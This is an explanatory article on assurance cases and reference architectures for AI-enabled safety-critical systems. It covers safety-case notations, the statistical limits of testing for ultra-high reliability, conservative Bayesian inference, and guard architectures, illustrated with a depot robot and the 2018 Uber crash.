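# Assurance cases and reference architectures for AI-enabled systems

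## What an assurance case and a reference architecture are

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and the practice has since spread to railways, military aircraft, healthcare and cars, and to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A reference architecture is a reusable template that engineers use to make particular designs. For a system that contains AI, the template can specify which other parts must surround the AI component, which claims and evidence the makers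 must produce, or both.

Published definitions of an assurance case differ in wording but agree on the main points. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by members of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines it as a reasoned and compelling argument that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) summarises the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which adds that the case must be open to audit and its assumptions explicit. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, uses "assurance" to mean grounds for confidence, which can be stronger or weaker, and distinguishes it from a guarantee, which it half-jokingly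 calls "ensurance".

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the British safety consultancy Adelard, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is the observations or analyses the case rests on, such as a test report or a reliability calculation. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims. Context defines what a claim means and where it applies. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without support.

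Take a small robot that carries parcels between buildings in a fenced depot yard beside a public road. A neural network steers it from camera images. A separate, much simpler device compares the robot's satellite position with a stored map of the fence. When any part of the robot comes within 2 metres of the fence, the device cuts power to the wheels and the brakes engage. A tiny assurance case for the robot could run as follows:

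- Top claim: the robot stays inside the fence while it makes deliveries.
- Context: the yard on the depot's site plan; the current model of the robot, with at most 40 kilograms of parcels and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second.
- Assumptions: the stored map shows the fence where it really stands, and the ground is free of ice.
- Argument: the robot can get out only by crossing the fence line, and the cut-off stops it short of that line wherever the network steers.
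- Sub-claim 1: the position that the device uses is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres. Evidence: a survey at 200 marked points in the yard.
- Sub-claim 2: the device cuts power within 0.2 seconds of the robot reaching the 2-metre limit. Evidence: a bench test log.
- Sub-claim 3: at full load and top speed, the robot stops within 0.8 metres of losing power. Evidence: braking trials on wet asphalt.

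The robot covers 0.3 metres in 0.2 seconds at top speed, so the worst case is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.6 metres, which leaves 0.4 metres to spare. That step is arithmetic, and nobody can reasonably dispute it. The step from the survey to sub-claim 1 is weaker, because 200 good readings make "never" plausible but don't prove it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls such steps inductive and expects any real case to contain them.

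An assurance case can also fail because an assumption is wrong. If the depot moves the fence and nobody updates the map, the top claim becomes false even though every test report is still accurate. Adelard notes that an explicit assumption can mark a matter that another party has to settle. Here, that party is the depot's manager.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In this example it is a robot loose on the road, and the case covers only that hazard. The robot can also run over somebody's foot inside the yard, so a full safety case would need claims about every hazard its authors had identified. The operating domain, which engineers also call the operational design domain or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed and assured to work. For the robot, it includes this yard and wet asphalt but excludes ice.

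Residual risk is what remains after all the safeguards are in place, and someone has to accept it. According to Adler and Klaes, the machinery standard EN ISO 12100 requires designers to first remove or limit the hazard itself, for instance with a motor too weak for high speed. Designers must then add protective mechanisms like the cut-off. Last, they must inform users about the intended use and the remaining risk, perhaps with a notice to keep the robot indoors in frost. A satellite error larger than any in the survey would still get past these measures.

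### Two ways to draw the case

A list works for three sub-claims, but real cases have far more, so engineers usually draw them in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, or claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, from Adelard.

| Part of the robot's case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim and sub-claims | "Goals", in rectangles | Claim nodes |
| Why stopping within 2 metres is enough | A "strategy", in a parallelogram | An argument node |
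| Survey, bench log, braking trials | "Solutions", in circles | Evidence nodes |
| Site plan, load and speed | A context node beside the top goal | Text inside the claim node |
| Correct map, no ice | Ovals marked with an A | Text accompanying the claim or argument |

In GSN, arrows run down from a goal to whatever supports it. A solid arrowhead means "supported by", and a hollow one, which points to context, assumptions and justifications, means "in context of". CAE arrows run the other way, from the evidence up to the claim. A GSN goal must be a full sentence with a single proposition in it, while a solution is a noun phrase such as "braking trial report", because a report is not itself a claim about the robot. Loops are not allowed, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. If the braking trials had not yet happened, the author would put a hollow diamond under sub-claim 3 to mark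 it as unfinished. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* offers the claim tree, a simplified GSN, for simpler needs.

Rushby regards the two notations as closely related but used differently. CAE users tend to explain at length why an argument step is valid, while GSN users tend to rely on the diagram to convey the main argument. In both notations, an author can omit the reasoning node when the step seems obvious. Rushby objects to this because different readers may then supply different reasons. In the robot example, omitting the strategy would leave three sub-claims under a top claim, with no explanation of why the limit is 2 metres rather than 1.

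Rushby also reports an unsettled question about context nodes. A node that reads "yard as on the site plan" could define the word "yard", or it could assert that the real yard matches the plan, which someone should then check. Rushby agrees with Patrick Graydon, who prefers the first reading, and would write anything that needs checking as an assumption or a further claim.

### Where safety cases came from

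The British nuclear industry began to use safety cases for reactor designs after the Windscale fire of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. According to Rushby, these early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. Structured safety cases arose in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers found no good way to fit computers into the safety case, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals.

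For some years people wrote those arguments in ordinary prose, and reviewers struggled with them. In 1995 a York group that included Tim Kelly and John McDermid reported having to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before it could see any argument in them. GSN grew out of a York project of the early 1990s and drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue. Its users published a common standard in 2011.

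The method spread to other industries after disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole British offshore industry. Reportable accidents there fell by more than 75% within a decade, but the industry also made other changes after Piper Alpha, so the drop alone doesn't show how much safety cases helped.

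### How a case differs from a checklist or a certificate

An assurance case explains in writing why particular evidence is needed, so that reviewers can challenge the reasoning. Rushby calls this explicit argument the chief novelty of the method. A checklist only specifies which evidence to produce. For example, DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit rationale for them, though the committee that wrote it presumably had good reasons.

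Checklists nevertheless have a strong record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements for what the software should do. But that record comes from aircraft much like their predecessors, so it is a weaker guide to new kinds of system.

Adler and Klaes find this weakness in the standards for industrial machinery. An engineer rates each safety function by risk, derives a Safety Integrity Level from the rating, and looks up the required development measures in a table. The writers of the tables assumed that programs would be written by hand and that safety functions would be simple, like an emergency stop. A mobile robot that swerves around a cyclist violates the second assumption. Because no one has written down why the measures should make a system safe, an auditor can confirm that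 every measure was taken and still miss the problem.

An assurance case contains the reasoning behind a decision that a certificate only records as made on a particular date, and that reasoning must remain true afterwards. For example, according to guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a site licence under the 1965 Act requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to arrange for the case to be reviewed and reassessed periodically.

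An assurance case can decay into a checklist, as the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 did. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board were killed. Its manufacturers had written the safety case, which described the aircraft as safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that 40% of the risks in the safety case lacked proper mitigation, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

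Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He objects that a GSN diagram starts from the answer, with "the system is safe" in the top box, and the people drawing it then look for support. He proposed the name "risk case" to counter this, but Feakins and colleagues report that the defence ministry considered and rejected the idea.

### Reference architectures

PYRAMID, a UK Ministry of Defence programme for aircraft software, provides an example of a reference architecture that does not involve AI. The ministry wants to reuse software within and across aircraft types, and to update it faster. Its *PYRAMID Exploiter's Pack Version 4.1* (2023) describes a set of standard components that form the core of the architecture. Each component covers one area of knowledge, such as predicting a trajectory, and has services through which other components can request information or action. Policies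 give common rules for people who build from the set. Examples called interaction views show how components could work together on a job such as planning a route, and a compliance guide explains how to judge whether a finished component conforms.

The components describe what the software does, but not which computer or aircraft it runs on. A programme such as the Typhoon fighter takes the components it needs, adds its own requirements and builds what the ministry calls a deployment. The ministry states that it did not create the architecture for any specific system and that users must make sure whatever they build is safe. Following the architecture therefore does not replace a safety case for the finished aircraft.

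The term has two senses for AI-enabled systems. The first is a system design in which a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, sits among sensors, backups and guards. Guards are components that check the learned component during operation and can override it. The fenced robot has such a design, with the cut-off as its guard.

In the second sense, the template is a standard structure of claims, evidence and reviews for each project to fill in. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the US government, has published a four-step process: discover what needs assurance, characterise and rank the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. Its assurance plan stays with the system after deployment so that people deciding whether to buy or use the system can consult it. Jin and Kapusta (2025) set out an assurance process for AI-enabled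 systems in the US Department of Defense. On a smaller scale, GSN users share argument patterns, which are reusable pieces of a case with blanks for the particulars. The phrase "assured AI reference architecture" covers templates for both designs and arguments, and no single standard appears to have that name.

The two senses connect because each box in a design becomes a claim to support. The robot's boxes are the satellite receiver, the steering network, the cut-off, and the motor with its brakes. Sub-claim 1 is about the receiver, sub-claim 2 is about the cut-off, and sub-claim 3 is about the brakes. The steering network needs no claim about the fence, because the guard is there so that the case doesn't have to rely on the part that is hardest to understand.

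An assurance case also needs claims about the connections between components. If the steering computer can switch the motor back on, the robot could stop 2 metres from the fence, start again and creep through the gate while all three sub-claims remain true. The robot's case doesn't rule this out, so it needs a fourth sub-claim, that only a person with a key can restore power, supported by a wiring inspection. An engineer who finds this gap can add the missing claim to the template so that the next project starts with it.

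### Why learned components strain the method

The case is harder to make when it relies on a learned component. Suppose the depot replaces the satellite receiver with a neural network that works out the robot's position from camera images, so that sub-claim 1 now rests on the network. Engineers normally break a broad software requirement down into precise ones and test the program against each, but the network has no such chain of written requirements. Dstl points out that training data partly take the place of requirements, so the network may not handle a situation missing from the data. A reviewer can read a conventional program line by line, but cannot tell how the network finds a position by reading its numbers. Test data from one sunny week are also poor evidence of how the network will perform in fog. Retraining the network after release, or moving it to a chip with less precise arithmetic,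 weakens the earlier evidence because it changes what the engineers tested. Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Error rates are also often much higher than safety engineers are used to. In 2022 Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, while the strictest Safety Integrity Level allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

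## Why testing alone cannot support the main safety claim

Testing can show that a system meets some targets, even if nobody can interpret its neural network. But the top claims of many safety cases concern failures so rare that a system could fail far more often than allowed and still pass every test its makers could feasibly run.

### A billion hours

American and European rules for airliners require catastrophic failures, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) estimates that all the aircraft of a modern type together make about 100 million to 1 billion flights, averaging 90 minutes, so critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability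 for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even a system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant but unknown rate r, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−rt). An observer with no other knowledge treats every value of r as equally plausible before the test. After n hours without failure, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, weights each value of r by e^(−rn), the chance that such a system would have passed. Averaging the chance of surviving m more hours over those weights gives

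chance of m more failure-free hours = n / (n + m).

A system that has run for some number of hours without failure has a one-half chance of running for the same number again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. Raising that chance to one half would take a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years (Bloomfield and Rushby round it to 115,000). Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

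Littlewood and Strigini admit that the assumption of complete ignorance is unrealistic. They therefore ask what an engineer must already believe about a system to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the engineer must put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises the estimate by only four percentage points.

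Finding and fixing faults through testing isn't enough to support the claim either, because the faults that show up most often are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Using test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated that between the 40th and 130th failures, the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that testing is also insufficient for software built from several separately written versions.

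### The rule of three

When a system handles separate cases, such as images, and each trial fails independently with probability q, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. So if a system has no failures in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such test runs would have produced at least one failure.

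An image classifier that labels 10,000 test images without a mistake may still be wrong about once in every 3,300 images. In a vehicle that processes ten images a second, that rate would produce about 11 errors an hour. Testers need 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the limit for the strictest Safety Integrity Level, and 3 billion to show a rate of at most 1 in a billion.

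These figures hold only if the trials are independent and come from the real operating conditions. Video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the 10,000 images come from 20 drives, and all the frames from one drive tend to succeed or fail together, the test amounts to something closer to 20 trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 14%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence is at best approximate for the classifiers in self-driving vehicles. The sample also fails to represent the real operating conditions if it leaves out some of them, as a week of sunny test data leaves out fog.

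The testers must also be able to recognise a failure, which is difficult for a classifier that decides when a vehicle should brake. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash, and someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also show that a failure log that does not separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

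### Conservative Bayesian inference

Regulators certify aircraft, and those aircraft have a good safety record, so certification must be relying on something besides test hours. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that careful development and analysis give grounds for believing that the software has no dangerous faults. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) showed how to combine that belief with testing. Its method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest.

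Let p be the probability, judged before the test, that the system has no dangerous faults. Otherwise it has at least one, and fails in any given hour with an unknown probability q. A faulty system survives n hours with probability x = (1 − q)^n, and survives n + m hours with probability x^(1+m/n). A fault-free system is certain to survive both. The chance of m more clean hours after n is the chance of surviving the whole period divided by the chance of surviving the first part:

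(p + (1 − p) · x^(1+m/n)) / (p + (1 − p) · x).

Because x is unknown, the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes this fraction smallest. Spreading the doubt over many values of q cannot make the fraction any smaller. The function x^(1+m/n) is convex, so its average over several values of x is never below its value at their average, and the denominator depends only on that average.

If m = 10n, the assessor wants a prediction for a period ten times as long as the test. With p = 0.95, the fraction reaches its minimum at x ≈ 0.784, where it is 0.9534/0.9892, or 0.964. With p = 0.5, the minimum is 0.596, at x ≈ 0.747. The table gives the guaranteed chance of surviving for other periods.

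| Prior probability of no faults | m = n | m = 10n | m = 100n | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.95 |

The worst case is a moderately rare fault, which for p = 0.95 and m = 10n means one that causes a failure about once in 4n hours. A system with that fault has a 78% chance of passing the test but, if it passes, only a 9% chance of surviving the next 10n hours. A fault that caused a failure every hour would seem worse, but the test would find it immediately. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that, for this reason, a prior that seems pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion.

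The guaranteed chance never falls below p, however long the system runs. This lower bound makes claims about a whole aircraft type possible, and it does not come from testing. At p = 0.95, the test raises the tenfold prediction only from 0.95 to 0.964. The test's main use is to limit the damage if the belief in fault-freeness is wrong. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that regulators and the public would hardly accept a 90% chance of perfect software if the other 10% could mean a failure on one flight in a hundred.

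Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make the same point about a single flight. Suppose that assessors are 99% sure that the chance of catastrophic failure is at most 10^−9 per flight, and certain that it is at most 10^−3 even if they are wrong. Their upper bound on the risk is then 0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3, or about 10^−5, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong, so claiming 10^−12 with the same confidence would barely lower it.

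### Bootstrapping

Assurance for a billion hours of operation can be built up in stages, a process safety engineers call bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for a new system's first year, when few copies are in service, confidence in about 100,000 hours might be enough. With a strong prior and the tenfold prediction above, that takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its operating hours add to the evidence and support a longer prediction for a larger fleet. With a tenfold prediction at each step, five failure-free steps take the total past a billion hours.

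*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that airliner certification already works like this, although nobody designed it to. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, against a lifetime total of 100 million or more, but they only have to support the first six months or so of operation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

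A fleet of self-driving vehicles must not grow faster than the evidence for its safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how fast it can grow. With a prior of about 0.92, a fleet's clean record supports 95% confidence in roughly five times as much future operation. For a fleet of constant size, two clean months therefore support that confidence for the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet completes the same amount of operation sooner, so one clean year supports that confidence for only about another year and a half. In their example, quadrupling the production rate after five years shortens the supported period from 7.2 years to 4.5.

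A single failure ends the process, because it proves that the system was not fault-free and the assessor assumed nothing else about q. The guaranteed chance of future survival therefore drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this severity for the early period, because if the target is fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 should alarm everyone.

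The formula also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, which may not be true after a change. After an update to the driving software, old evidence counts only to the extent that there is reason to think the update did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a vehicle that moves to a new operating context. After 200 clean scenarios there, adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old context raises confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, and further old evidence adds almost nothing.

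### Where the prior comes from

Everything above depends on p, so its value needs justification. One source of evidence is the record of the people and methods that produced the software. Littlewood and Strigini show that this record provides little support by itself. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A prior of 0.95 would need 18 successes out of 18 in sufficiently similar projects, and nobody can be certain that the earlier products were free of faults.

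Understanding the design is the stronger source of evidence. Engineers trace each requirement into the program, review the code and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically. Rushby and colleagues interpret DO-178C as requiring software for more critical functions to meet more objectives, each of which should raise the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. A high p is plausible for a simple device like the depot robot's cut-off.

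Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires a justified prior probability, p, that a system has no dangerous faults. Engineers can rarely justify one for a large neural network because they cannot trace or review it as they would conventional software, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems built on such a network may be ineligible for CBI. Often the network is already known to make mistakes. If a classifier mislabels one image in a thousand and such a mistake can be dangerous, p is zero and the worst-case formula guarantees nothing.

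Bishop and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to replace the claim of "no faults" with "a failure rate below some very small bound". An assessor can support this second claim with simulation, laboratory tests and experience of similar systems. Over a short enough period, the two claims are practically equivalent. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, that rate adds at most 1% to the risk, so the developer can treat the car as if it might be fault-free. Over a billion kilometres, the approximation no longer works, and the developer needs better evidence to support a smaller bound. Pilot fleets can start this way, but the developer still has to justify confidence in the bound, and road testing hasn't yet provided that justification.

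### Modest targets

Statistical testing works well when the target is modest. British nuclear guidance from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free, representative trials support that figure at 95% confidence, which is expensive but possible. A nuclear plant gets the rest of its safety from separate protective systems. The general safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that it can hardly demonstrate the most extreme levels of reliability.

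Modest reliability targets also require much less prior confidence in the software. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many tests would give 99% confidence that the software will handle 46 further demands without failure. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free tests. A more cautious assessor keeps only three probabilities from that assumption: that the software fails less than once in a million demands, between once in a million and once in 10,000, or more than once in 10,000. This assessor starts out 99.99% sure that the software fails more than once in 10,000 demands, and needs 46,861 failure-free tests. One failure no longer rules out the claim, but raises the total to 52,320 tests.

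This arithmetic requires no understanding of how the software works, so it also applies to learned components. The depot's position-finding network might only have to be right 999 times in 1,000 because a separate guard handles its mistakes. In that case, 3,000 error-free trials are enough, provided they are independent and cover the yard in every condition the robot will meet.

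## Architectures that guard an AI component

How hard it is to build a guard that catches the position-finding network's mistakes depends on what information the guard needs about the robot's surroundings and whether it can get that information without using AI.

### Perception, world model and action

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving car or similar system into a perception subsystem and an action subsystem, with a world model between them. The perception subsystem uses sensor data to build the world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. The action subsystem uses that picture to plan what to do next and operates the controls. Learned components often handle perception and sometimes choose the actions.

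A June 2025 revision of their 2024 paper splits the world model in two. The local model records the system's current surroundings, which for a car are the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions of other road users. The domain model describes how those things behave, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and check it, because much of it is physics. Without machine learning, however, they can build only a crude local model of a busy street. A guard that calculates whether a car can stop in time needs both models, because even a correct domain model gives the wrong answer if the local model supplies the wrong distance.

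Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two views of how to assure an AI-enabled system. From what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler components that they can assure by conventional methods. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance in the AI itself, through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. At the dependability extreme, the assurance case does not rely on the AI at all, so its top claim must hold even if the AI is wrong at the worst moment. At the other extreme, the top claim depends on the AI behaving well.

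Most designs fall between the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability end, and their approach has a precedent in how engineers handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. They object that work from the trustworthiness perspective often lacks a realistic assessment of the potential harms or the confidence needed. Much of it aims at robustness, which means that small changes in an image don't change the network's answer. Researchers can guarantee robustness only for relatively simple networks, and a robust network can still be wrong.

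A guard for a car may itself need AI to perceive the road, so Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish assured guards, which use no AI, from unassured guards, which depend on AI, usually for perception. They put the failure rate at roughly 1 in 1,000 for weak assurance, 1 in a million for modest assurance and 1 in a billion for strong assurance.

### Backup guards and action guards

Their paper lists eight architectures.

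| | Design | What engineers can assure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI action, with no guard | Nothing |
| 2 | AI with a backup guard that uses no AI | Whatever the backup enforces |
| 3 | AI with an action guard that reads the AI's own local model | Nothing |
| 4 | AI with both an action guard and a backup guard | Whatever the backup enforces |
| 5 | Two perception systems with separate local models, one for the AI's actions and one for the action guard | Nothing |
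| 6 | Two perception systems feeding one local model, which the AI's actions and the action guard share | The whole system, but only weakly |
| 7 | Two perception systems feeding one local model, with an action guard and a backup guard | Whatever the backup enforces, and weakly that it will seldom have to act |
| 8 | The same parts as 7, with several backup guards and a detector that selects one to suit the conditions | Whatever the selected backup enforces |

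Without a guard, the AI component must meet every safety requirement itself. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) call this a single-channel design in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. They think it may be acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, but probably not where requirements are stricter, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails.

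A backup guard has its own source of information, so an error in the AI's world model can't mislead it. The depot robot's original cut-off, with its satellite receiver and stored map, is one example. Another is a conventional navigation system that overrides an unmanned aircraft's AI when the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace. Engineers can assure such a design however badly the network behaves, but only for the property the guard enforces. Sometimes they can change the job to make a backup guard feasible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it wouldn't need sophisticated perception.

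On public roads, the nearest equivalent is automatic emergency braking, which covers only some of the hazards. One study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, and a forward collision is only one way for a car to do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby also report American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. They mention the counter-argument that a guard need not understand the many circumstances that lead to crashes, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. The guard's makers would still have to show that it always chooses the right response.

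An action guard checks each planned action against the local model that the AI used to make the plan. For example, REDriver compares a car's planned path with Chinese traffic law. Engineers can verify that the guard applies its rules correctly. But if perception misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from the model and the guard approves the plan. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such a guard may be verified but not assurable.

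Adding a backup to an action guard makes the system assurable again, but all the assurance comes from the backup. The action guard should still stop many bad plans early, so the backup has to brake hard less often.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. It was just before ten at night, but the road was dry and had street lighting.

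The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle, according to the NTSB's list of events, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time, far more than it needs to stop. At 5.2 seconds before impact the lidar, a laser range sensor, classified her as "other", and over the next two and a half seconds its classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". It changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 seconds and "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds. The software that combined the sensor data also changed which sensor it prioritised. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each new classification reset the tracking, so the system did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

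An action guard using this world model would have had little basis for intervening until the last moments. The model showed an object beside the car's lane with no established direction of travel, so even a perfect calculation based on it would have predicted no collision.

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking could have served as a backup guard using its own information, but Uber had disabled it. Uber said it was incompatible with the self-driving system at the time, Streetsblog USA reported. Uber's developers had also disabled their own system's emergency braking and steering, which were known to behave erratically. That left the operator as the last guard, and the system alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had been watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test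 car from two to one.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but add that nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods.

### Two perception systems

One response to a faulty world model is to give the action guard a second perception system, with different software and perhaps different sensors. The guard's local model can be simpler than the main one. To predict how objects will move, the main system must distinguish a cyclist from a parked car and even detect where a pedestrian is looking. The guard could treat them all as unlabelled objects and draw a generous safety box around each. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is hard to produce credible evidence for the intuition that a simpler model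 is more trustworthy. The guard may also raise a false alarm if the two models disagree. They rate this design as no more assurable than a guard that shares the AI's model, unless something compares the two models. Their 2025 revision is slightly more favourable, allowing that the second perception system could bring some benefit.

They prefer to combine both perception systems into a single local model and suggest using predictive processing. The system uses its model to predict what each sensor will report next, compares the prediction with the actual report, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. A small error means the world is changing as expected. A large one triggers a slower and more thorough analysis. Suppose a vehicle that the car has been tracking ahead suddenly vanishes. The analysis could yield the explanation that something is hiding it, such as a white truck against clouds.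 The system could then add a possible truck to the model, and the car could change lanes cautiously.

The pattern of errors can also help locate the problem. In Dstl-sponsored safety-case templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest that if only the front cameras disagree with the model, the sun may be dazzling them, but if most of the sensors disagree, something in the world has probably changed.

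#### How much a second system adds

If two perception systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, it is tempting to multiply the rates and claim that both fail together only once in 100 million. The correct rule is

chance that both fail = (chance that the first fails) × (chance that the second fails when the first has failed).

The second factor is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. If the second system also fails in 1% of the cases where the first fails, the probability that both fail is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, which is a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

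The two systems can fail together this often even if they have no parts in common. Suppose that 1 scene in 100 is hard to interpret, and that each system misreads 1 in 100 of the hard scenes, independently of the other, and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails in 1 scene in 10,000, and both fail in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of all scenes, which is again one in a million.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hard scene from San Francisco, in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included this, and they point out that such cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers deal with more of them.

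Testing can't establish independence at the level that the multiplied figure requires. By the rule of three, showing that the second system also fails in at most 1 in 10,000 of the first system's failures takes 30,000 failures of the first, with the second succeeding every time. If the first system fails once per 10,000 demands, that means 300 million demands, as many as testers would need to show the combined rate directly. Testers can feasibly show that the second system fails in at most 1 in 10 of the first system's failures, which takes only 30 failures, or about 300,000 demands. The combined rate is then about 1 in 100,000.

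The same caution applies to much less reliable sensors. In one example from the Dstl-sponsored templates, two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles, and the proposed claim is that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time. That figure comes from multiplying 0.15 by 0.15, which assumes the cameras fail independently, so the template calls for test results that demonstrate independence. If the second camera also missed half of the vehicles that the first missed, both would miss 7.5%. In another example, a majority vote of five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time is right 99.1% of the time. But if an object never appeared in the training data, all five may fail to identify it.

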